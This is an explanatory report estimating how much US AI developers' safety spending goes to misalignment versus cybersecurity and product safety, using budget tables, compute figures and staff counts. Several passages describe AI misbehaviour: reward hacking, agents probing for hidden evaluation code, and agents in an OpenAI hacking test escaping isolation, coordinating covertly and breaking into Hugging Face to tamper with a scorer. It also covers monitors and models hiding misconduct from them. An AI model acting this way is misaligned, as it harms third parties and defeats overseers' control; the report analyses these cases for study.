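# How much US AI safety spending goes to AI pursuing its own objectives, compared with cybersecurity and product safety

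## What counts as work on AI pursuing its own objectives

AI safety is work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. In the United States, AI developers, federal agencies and charitable foundations pay for it. The term covers cybersecurity, which includes keeping attackers away from AI systems and defending other computers against attacks made with AI. It also covers product safety, which means making products such as chatbots reliable and hard to abuse. A third kind of work addresses the risk that an AI system may act on objectives that neither its developers nor its users intended. How much money goes to each depends heavily on how the work is classified, because the same engineers, tools and computers often serve more than one purpose.

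Much of the evidence is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### Three purposes

Misalignment, or "AI pursuing its own objectives", means that an AI system acts on objectives that its developers and users did not intend. An objective here is whatever the system's behaviour reliably works toward, so the phrase does not imply consciousness or desire. Alignment research is work meant to prevent, detect or correct misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for very capable systems, gives an example of the harm, in which a model's confident answers pass checks by human overseers even though the model has learned enough to tell that they are wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*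 (2026) gives an example of alignment research, in which training rewards a model for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely, when it cannot do the task properly.

AI cybersecurity means protecting AI systems and their weights from attackers, and defending other systems against attacks made with AI. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A typical harm would be a criminal group or a foreign government stealing a model that is good at hacking. Typical work would be reducing the number of employees who can access the weights without anyone else's approval. A draft guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government standards body, divides the field into three overlapping areas: securing AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend"), and thwarting attacks that use AI ("Thwart").

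Product safety means making a released AI product reliable and keeping it from harming its users or being misused by them. OpenAI's public page *Safety at every step* lists child safety, private information, deep fakes, bias and elections. The harm may be as ordinary as bad advice. One lawsuit, mentioned in a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, claims that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, advised an engineer to stop taking seizure medication. Product safety work includes testing a chatbot's medical answers before release and teaching it to refuse requests for help with a crime.

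A wrong answer from an AI system can be a product safety problem or a misalignment problem, and the two can look identical from outside. Shah and colleagues separate them by what the system "knows", a word they use very broadly. If an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance, they call the harm a mistake and expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with it. If the system has the information and causes the harm anyway, against the developer's intent, they call it misalignment. An outside reader can rarely tell from a budget which of these a project addresses, and has to rely on the target stated in the project's documents.

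Another reason to count misuse and misalignment separately is that work on misalignment may make misuse more likely. A system that reliably follows its user's wishes will also follow a malicious user's wishes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although it holds that techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. If this is right, money spent on one problem can make the other slightly worse, and a single total for "safety" hides that.

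### How training produces an unintended objective

Developers train a model to behave as they want rather than writing out its behaviour as a list of rules. In reinforcement learning, one of the main methods, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. The procedure uses only the score, so if an attempt scores well without doing the task the developer wanted done, training reinforces that behaviour too.

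Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. OpenAI illustrates it with a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which a program learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. In a recent case, OpenAI set an agent, a model that works through many steps on its own with tools such as a command line, to recreate a software package. The agent got hold of the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Its written reasoning included the question of whether this was allowed, but the agent went ahead without answering it.

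A single cheat reflects a flaw in the scoring. Cheating becomes more like an objective when training repeatedly rewards the same kind of cheat and the habit carries over to new settings. OpenAI reviewed a training run and found that its models increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this conduct, and the company thinks this reinforcement "may have contributed" to similar conduct in later tests. That caution is fair because a rising rate does not by itself establish the cause.

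Developers could punish cheating whenever they detect it, but Shah and colleagues warn that a model trained against the verdicts of the system monitoring it may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. Visible cheating could then turn into the case that worries alignment researchers most, a model whose objective differs from the intended one while everything it produces looks right. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 recommend a related precaution, that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

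### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the test, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks found unauthorised ways to leave messages for one another and to get online, and they began looking for help on other companies' computers. By July 13, without any person telling them to, they had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and had taken credentials and some private data.

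OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research to investigate the agents' conduct. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and 700 joined the attack. The investigators also read the agents' written reasons for joining. The most common was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, and they reasoned that the scorer would probably reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have raised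 their scores.

The harm was therefore a security breach caused by the models' own conduct. Anyone classifying the event has to choose between the harm and the cause, and people have chosen differently. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part on July 21, it published the notice under the heading "Security" and called the event a security incident. Five weeks later it described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasized that people had missed the warning signs. OpenAI partly concedes this, since one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May.

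The incident counts as misalignment under the definition above, because OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could solve the tasks and had not asked them to deceive the scorer, let alone break into another company. Arguably, the agents had no objective of their own, since they were trying to pass a test that people had given them. A Hugging Face employee who worked on that company's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which counts against reading the episode as a machine rebellion. But a reader who reserves the phrase "its own objectives" for hidden, long-lasting goals would have to leave out both this incident and much of what developers now pay for as alignment.

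The evidence about motive is good because the independent investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the breach, the quality of the safeguards and the planned repairs, so on those matters there is only the company's account. OpenAI says that when it later ran the same kind of test with the set-up and instructions of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If so, fairly ordinary measures around the model would have prevented most of the harm without changing what the model had learned to pursue.

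Other developers reported break-ins by their models in the same months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Meta's case is a weaker example because Meta said that a misconfigured test had let its model reach the internet, and people who set up a hacking test wrongly are part of the cause.

The spending that followed the Hugging Face incident is similarly mixed. The plan of action in OpenAI's technical report responds to the incident under separate headings for infrastructure security, monitoring of the models' reasoning, model alignment and incident response. A count of all four would include network repairs that any company would make after a break-in, but counting only "alignment" would leave out the effort to catch misaligned agents in the act.

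### A procedure for sorting the work

Governments that give foreign aid have faced a similar problem. A dam or clinic may help a country adapt to climate change even if nobody built it for that purpose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include most rich countries, began marking aid projects by policy goal in the late 1990s. Its current handbook, *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), tells donors to go by the purpose stated in a project's documents and ignore beneficial side effects. A project that strengthens a health system because climate change is spreading water-borne disease gets the climate marker, but a project that strengthens a health system to treat the same diseases doesn't get it if climate played no part in the design.

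The scheme also has grades. IATI's *Policy Significance*, part of a publishing standard for aid data, defines a "principal" objective as one fundamental to the activity and a "significant" objective as one that is important but not the main reason for it. The test for a principal objective is "Would the activity have been undertaken without this objective?"

The same approach works for AI safety, with three questions about each piece of work.

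The first question is who or what the adversary is. Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile system. An outside attacker suggests that the work is cybersecurity. A careless or malicious user suggests product safety, and so does the absence of any adversary, as when a chatbot gets a fact wrong. If the work guards against the model itself, that suggests it addresses misalignment. Shah and colleagues caution that real cases mix these categories. They give the hypothetical example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights.

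The next test is whether the work would still be needed if the model had no unintended objectives. A company would still need to lock its server rooms, but it would not need research on detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. The answer does not depend on whether the work is also commercially useful. A coding agent that fakes its test results is a poor product as well as a misaligned one, but work to stop the faking would be unnecessary if the agent had no tendency to fake results.

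The last question is what the funder says the work is for. It is usually the only one of the three that can be answered from documents, but it is also the easiest to distort, since a company gains from calling ordinary engineering "safety". Labels also change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed cybersecurity as an established category of dangerous capability, and deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards as research topics without mature tests. A tally by those categories would have made misalignment look minor. Some decisions have two stated purposes. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story of November 30, 2026, gives both stronger security and better alignment as Anthropic's reasons for delaying training by at least six weeks.

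A strict count includes only work whose stated target is misalignment. It excludes a project with "alignment" in its title if the answers to the questions about the adversary and about need both indicate a different target. A wide count adds work that helps against misalignment but is done mainly for another purpose. It is looser than the OECD's scheme, which would exclude work that helps only as a side effect, so it gives an upper limit more than an estimate.

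### Five hard cases

**Training on human feedback.** People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Ordinary feedback training belongs only in the wide count, although one could argue that all of it is alignment research because it is how a model comes to have acceptable objectives. A developer would pay for it anyway, since there is hardly a product to sell without it, and much of it teaches the model to be polite, clear and unwilling to help with crimes. Shah and colleagues place training against harmful requests under misuse. A model can also learn to game feedback, for instance by giving answers that merely sound right to the person judging them. The strict count includes training aimed specifically at preventing cheating or deception. It also includes research on what Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight, which means better ways of judging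 a model's work when the task is hard for people to check.

**Interpretability** research tries to work out what a model is doing, and why, from its internal workings. Asking who the adversary is does not help much in classifying this work, because a better view of a model's internals is useful against almost any threat. Shah and colleagues call it an enabler, meaning that it makes other defences work better, and the same techniques can serve different purposes. They list a model's internal activity among the signals that can reveal a user with bad intentions, while OpenAI uses small detectors of the same general kind to flag worrying conduct by its own agents. Projects therefore have to be classified by the funder's statement. A project that sets out to find hidden objectives or deception goes in the strict count. General study of how models work goes in the wide count, and a project that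 examines a model's internals only to make it run faster goes in neither.

**Monitoring of agents.** Monitoring means checking a model's actions and written reasoning, usually with another model, to catch unwanted behaviour. Shah and colleagues list it twice, once against users who seek dangerous help and once against the model. Screening what users ask for is product safety, even if it uses the same software as monitoring the model. Watching what agents do on their own belongs in the strict count when the funder describes it in those terms. OpenAI does so for a system that it estimates adds 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watches (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes separate automated "security" and "alignment" investigators within that system.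 The security investigators are the ones that look for an agent escaping its test environment, so the adversary is still the model despite their name. A monitor that looks mainly for outsiders hijacking an agent would be cybersecurity.

**Sandboxing.** A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Software companies use sandboxes to run any code they do not trust, and would still do so if every model were perfectly aligned, so most sandboxing belongs only in the wide count. Some recent spending, however, is meant to guard against the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on isolation during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. This extra isolation substitutes for alignment. It fits what Shah and colleagues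 describe as a second line of defence, which treats the AI system like an employee who may turn against the company. It can go in the strict count if the accounts show it separately. Otherwise, all sandboxing spending stays in the wide count.

**Protection of model weights.** This work normally guards against thieves, and Shah and colleagues class it under misuse. The physical measures may be indistinguishable from sandboxing. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the purpose is to make the weights harder to steal. OpenAI cuts its clusters off from the internet, which is much the same engineering, but does so to keep the models in. The strict count excludes weight protection. The wide count includes it only to the extent that the same controls would also stop a model from copying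 itself out.

### One budget, counted both ways

Suppose a developer announces that it spends 100 units on safety. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They also rely on a breakdown within each budget line, which outsiders seldom have.

| Line in the budget | Units | Strict count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on preventing and detecting unintended objectives | 7 | 7 | 7 |
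| Interpretability | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Monitoring of agents' own conduct | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on human feedback | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| Sandboxing | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Protection of model weights | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Screening of users' requests | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Child safety, privacy, bias and elections | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Security of the company's ordinary networks | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **24** | **66** |

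Misalignment's share of spending is 24% on the strict count and 66% on the wide one, though the work being done is the same. Feedback training accounts for 23 of the 42 percentage points between them, so how it is classified matters more than all the other classification decisions combined. Even the strict figure falls to 16% if an accountant files agent monitoring under security because its alerts go to the security team.

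How spending is counted also changes how misalignment ranks against the other two purposes. If each unit counts only toward its main purpose, misalignment ranks last with 24, behind cybersecurity with 31 and product safety with 43, and 2 units of general interpretability are left over. If all three purposes are counted broadly, misalignment ranks first with 66, ahead of product safety with 45 and cybersecurity with 43. The broad count for product safety includes all feedback training, screening and user protection, while the one for cybersecurity includes the security of ordinary networks and model weights, all sandboxing and the monitoring of agents. The three shares then add up to 154% of the budget because some work counts toward more than one purpose.

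## What AI companies spend, in money and computing power

Real companies do not publish a budget like the invented one above. Outsiders have to rely on the accounts a company files when it sells shares to the public, and on occasional statements about how it divides its computing power, or compute. Compute is usually a frontier developer's largest cost, but it is hard to classify because the same chips can be used to train a new model, serve customers or run alignment experiments.

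### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is the AI developer one would most expect to report safety spending separately, so its accounts are the best test of what developers' accounts can reveal about it. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in its case the responsible development of advanced AI. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits to the Securities and Exchange Commission before it offers shares to the public.

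An AI company's income statement groups its costs by the part of the business that incurs them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes three main costs. Cost of revenue is the expense of running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for paying customers. Research and development (R&D) is mostly compute for training and studying new models, plus the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud platforms take when they resell Claude.

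This scheme has no separate line for alignment research. Researchers' salaries and the compute for their experiments would normally fall under R&D, along with the cost of training the next model. Spending on cybersecurity and product safety is just as hard to identify. For example, a company could reasonably count screening requests as part of the cost of serving customers.

Compute costs appear in all three lines, so Anthropic also reports a total for them. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion, or 27%. Tom's Hardware subtracted that amount and another $640 million, its upper estimate for free use of Claude, and estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads"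 and does not disclose how it decides the split.

Anthropic's amended filing on November 2 extended its accounts to the end of September. Operating expenses for the nine months were $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, puts compute spending in the third quarter at $9.86 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported that compute costs for the nine months had risen by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the same period of 2025.

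None of the reported figures is specific to safety, let alone alignment. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on Reuters' review of a confidential draft in September, said that Anthropic had not disclosed how much it spent on safety research. Press accounts of the public version and its amendment give costs by function and for compute, but not for safety. US accounting rules require a company to state its total R&D cost but not to divide it by subject.

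In the draft, Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It did not explain how it settles this trade-off.

The amended accounts include $2.1 billion for Anthropic's donation programme over the nine months, about 6% of operating expenses. Nearly all of that was a non-cash charge for matching donations. This is charitable giving rather than research inside the company, though it is easy to mistake for safety spending. Anthropic also says it gives about 6% of its research compute to safety, as discussed below, but the two figures are unrelated.

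Other costs of safety never appear as expenses. The Indian Express reported from the public filing that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The cost of that delay is mostly forgone income from the model, and it counts as cybersecurity. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement, part of which would be product safety, would show up as lower revenue, not higher spending.

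If a prospectus doesn't mention safety spending, that is only weak evidence that the company spends little on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who covers AI, read the filing closely and argued that Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He thought it treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has a reason to do this when courting investors, and a reason to make its safety effort look large when writing for the public.

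### Epoch AI's breakdown

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has broken down spending at three developers for which it found enough data. They are Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies had to release detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
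|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for R&D | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| **Total expenses** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |

These categories group spending by what the company bought rather than by purpose, so safety does not appear here either. Compute for R&D is the largest item at all three companies, so a developer could have many alignment researchers and still spend only a small share of its money on alignment if those researchers got little compute.

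The Anthropic column also gives a rough idea of how far off press reports can be. Epoch AI based it on reporting by The Information, a technology news site, and called its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. Anthropic later reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025 in its draft prospectus, about 30% above Epoch AI's total. The prospectus figure for compute was much closer to Epoch AI's, at $7.33 billion compared with $6.8 billion. One likely reason for the larger gap in operating expenses is that Epoch AI started from a projected loss that excluded depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on equipment.

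### Other developers and the law

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratories and xAI are all part of much larger listed companies, whose accounts would not show an alignment budget unless the parent company chose to disclose it. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, publishes a single R&D total that also covers its search engine, phones and cloud services. Meta's R&D total also covers its social networks and headsets. xAI's business is now part of SpaceX, which makes rockets and satellites and listed its shares in June 2026.

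Those companies could still publish a share of compute. Anthropic argued in September that other developers should regularly publish measurements like its own, which suggests it thought they weren't already doing so. The estimates below cover only Anthropic and OpenAI because comparable figures for other companies are missing. Companies without figures may spend much or little.

State laws have so far focused on plans and incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The framework must cover the security of model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company could evade oversight, so it touches on both cybersecurity and misalignment.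 Developers do not have to disclose what they spend on either. The dollar amounts in the statute serve other purposes, such as the $500 million revenue threshold that determines which developers count as large and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to disclose spending. Illinois's frontier AI law is better known for outside audits, but an auditor can check that a developer follows its own safety plan without publishing what the plan costs. Federal investigators can demand more. In October, the Federal Trade Commission formally asked Anthropic for information on consumer protection, data privacy and the safety and security of its products. Companies' answers to such demands normally stay confidential.

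A law about frameworks can still help classify spending, because a published framework lists the measures a company has adopted and the purpose of each. Readers need that information to decide whether a measure belongs in the strict or the wide count. The framework doesn't show how much the company spends on each measure.

### Anthropic's figure of 6%

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D. The sample covered one week, July 13 to 20, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's accounts give no comparable figure for money. The paper also proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI itself performs, and how well they oversee their AI agents.

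The 6% is a share of Anthropic's R&D compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and 6% of that is about $360 million. This is 4% of Anthropic's total compute bill for those months and about 2% of its operating expenses, which were $17 billion (revenue of $16.3 billion plus an operating loss of $693 million).

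The dollar figure depends on assumptions that may be wrong. One week in July may not represent six months, and Anthropic may define "AI R&D" differently from Tom's Hardware. The calculation also assumes that all compute costs the same, but in the third quarter Anthropic paid $5 billion for short-term capacity at considerably higher prices than its long-term contracts.

A small share of a fast-growing total can still be a lot of money. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic spent nearly a third as much on safety compute in the first half of 2026 as it had spent a year earlier on compute for all training, research and internal use, a total Tom's Hardware put at $1.2 billion. That is encouraging if what matters is the amount of alignment research, but less so if alignment has to keep pace with the models, because the rest of the research budget grew as well.

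Anthropic called its estimate conservative, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported, and noted that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. Both points suggest that 6% understates the company's effort on safety. The figure may still overstate its effort on alignment alone, because Anthropic's safety work also includes preventing misuse and press accounts of the figure give no breakdown.

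It is also unclear whether the 6% includes monitoring. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and it runs an automated check on every action before an agent takes it. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the published share as compute for "safety monitoring", while other outlets wrote of safety work in general. If monitoring is included, the share could rise simply because the company runs more agents, without any new research on why models misbehave.

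News reports also gave a figure of 12%, but disagreed about what it meant. Business Today, Mint and The Indian Express took it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven R&D, meaning research that AI systems carry out largely by themselves, and Ghaffary read it in a similar way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-driven R&D made up 12% of all R&D compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. Although four outlets disagree with EconoTimes, they could still be wrong, since reporters can share a misreading. EconoTimes' version fits two policies it says Anthropic discussed in the same post, reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. The 6% figure is safer to use because it is the same on either reading.

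All these numbers come from Anthropic itself. The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it and monitor such measurements. Their monitoring could give outsiders better reason to trust the share, provided the evaluators also check what the company counts as safety.

### OpenAI's promise of 2023

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to that point to a new Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

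The pledge was for a fixed amount of compute, a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, although people often remember it as a fifth of everything the company has. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team was due 20 units, however much the company bought afterwards. If OpenAI later held 500 units, those 20 would fulfill the pledge and make up 4% of the total.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get compute for its research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in reply that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

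In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team had received 1 to 2%. This may be a share of all OpenAI's compute at the time, whereas the pledge was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had when it made the pledge. If so, the two figures match only if OpenAI's compute grew at least tenfold in ten months. A better defence is that the pledge ran for four years and most of the compute was still to come, but OpenAI closed the team before anyone could test that.

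The episode is unusually useful for a strict count because the team's sole purpose was to keep AI systems from acting against human intentions, while most later percentages are for "safety" and include other work. It also shows that the computing power a company promises a team can differ greatly from what the team receives. A company can reserve chips for a team, assign them elsewhere when it needs them for a product, and still accurately say that it reserved them. The most informative figure would be the computing power that alignment researchers actually used over a stated period.

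### OpenAI's compute after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's more recent figures date from after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September that 5 to 10% of compute had moved to safety work. As reported, the remark leaves unclear whether he meant all of OpenAI's compute or only its research compute, and whether the percentage is the new total for safety or an addition to earlier safety work. The second distinction matters because, for example, a company that raises safety's share of its compute from 3% to 10% has moved only 7%.

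OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used for the work it monitors. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the 2023 pledge and has a much smaller base. If the monitored work made up a tenth of the company's compute, for example, monitoring would add 2% to the total. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the system covers the riskiest work and that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring.

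Monitoring that uses a fifth as much compute as the work it covers would have to cover about 26% of everything else OpenAI runs to reach 5% of the company's compute, and about 56% to reach 10%. A system restricted to the riskiest work probably covers less than that. If Chen's figure is right and refers to all compute, most of the shift would then have gone to something else, such as research, testing or stronger isolation.

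In August OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. A pause like this can raise safety's share of compute without any additional safety work. For example, if safety uses 5 of a company's 100 units of compute and the company leaves 20 units of training capacity idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 5% to just over 6%.

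Constantin reported that during the pause OpenAI used some of its capacity to test its research systems for weaknesses and to run smaller training jobs and evaluations that tried out its safeguards. Those training jobs could reasonably count as safety work, but the company also learns from them how to train its next model. Both the size of the shift and the share of it that counts as alignment research depend on whether the 5 to 10% includes these jobs.

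### A dollar estimate for OpenAI

If OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, Chen's 5 to 10% would be $2.5 billion to $5 billion. The $50 billion is a round figure for planned spending, not audited spending. This rough estimate would be correct only if the percentage applied to all compute for the whole year and all safety work were alignment research. The table below relaxes those conditions one at a time.

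| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute spending in 2026 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Part that the percentage applies to | One half: $25 billion | All: $50 billion |
| Share moved to safety | 5%: $1.25 billion | 10%: $5 billion |
| Part of the year covered | One third: $0.42 billion | One half: $2.5 billion |
| Part of safety that is alignment | One quarter: $0.10 billion | Three quarters: $1.9 billion |

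The low case assumes that Chen meant compute for research and that research takes half the total. Anthropic's research share was about two thirds in the first half of 2026. A lower share is plausible at OpenAI because ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, according to Sacra, and serving them takes a lot of compute.

The shift covers four months of the year if it began in early September, and more than five if it began on July 20, when OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in. Half a year is a reasonable upper value because a company that keeps adding capacity spends more in the later months.

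The share of safety work that is alignment research is a guess. OpenAI's response to the break-in mixed alignment with ordinary security work, so neither zero nor 100% is believable. A broader count would come closer to the $0.42 billion and $2.5 billion in the row above, although some of that money would still go to work that does little about misalignment.

The result is $100 million to $1.9 billion, or 0.2% to 3.8% of the assumed compute budget. Even the high estimate is below the simple range of $2.5 billion to $5 billion. The starting figure could also be far off, since Epoch AI's total for Anthropic differs from the company's own accounts.

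The estimate counts only the compute that OpenAI moved, so it leaves out all salaries and the alignment research OpenAI was already doing before the summer. If Chen's percentage was the new total, not an addition, it already includes part of that earlier research, and adjusting for the part of the year undercounts that research.

Applying the same guess of one quarter to three quarters to Anthropic's $360 million gives $90 million to $270 million of alignment compute in the first half of 2026, or 1% to 3% of the company's compute bill. The two companies' ranges overlap, but they cover different periods and only OpenAI's measures a change, so they cannot show which company does more.

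The estimate for OpenAI depends most on how its safety work is split between alignment and everything else, since that split alone changes the estimate threefold. OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by reporting compute under the separate headings it already uses in its plan of action after the Hugging Face incident.

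## How many people at AI companies work on it

Figures for computing power leave out researchers' time, which a count of the people doing alignment research would partly capture. Frontier developers have been unwilling to provide a count, so outsiders make their own from what employees and companies post online.

### Counting from public profiles

A count of safety staff starts with a list of people who appear to work at a company. Most names come from LinkedIn, where people post their own job histories, and the rest come from company websites and news articles. The counter then uses job titles, team names and descriptions of past work to decide who works on safety, and divides that number by the company's total staff to get the share of staff who work on safety.

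Job titles cause much of the error in these headcounts. "Member of technical staff" can mean a researcher who studies deception in models or an engineer who makes training run faster, so a count that includes or excludes everyone with that title will be wrong. Published papers show what some of these people work on, but many engineers publish nothing.

People who do alignment work as part of another job are even harder to find. Suppose five engineers on a reinforcement learning team each spend one day a week fixing tasks on which a model could cheat. Together they do the work of one "full-time equivalent", but a search of their profiles would probably find no safety staff. A company can also easily say that everybody works on safety, since no outsider can check.

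Counting contractors, fellows or bug bounty participants as safety staff overstates safety's share if the company's total covers only its regular payroll. Safety fellows may have temporary contracts, and bug bounty participants are usually outsiders paid for reporting flaws.

Profiles also go out of date, and people in this field change jobs often. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. If the people who left had not yet updated their profiles, a count based on profiles could have been almost double the true number.

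Job advertisements are another public source, though they show whom a company wants to hire rather than whom it employs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, categorized the openings at leading developers in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety, but they report that 21 chip-related openings were 3% of OpenAI's list, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. Alignment positions would normally be some of those 50. They warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none.

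### The Glass.ai count

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column published on March 18, gives a count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to provide staff figures, so Olson used Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which ran an automated search of LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work.

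According to a column in Mint, 373 people at the four companies worked full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy. That was about 3.4% of the companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, and the other three had 254 combined.

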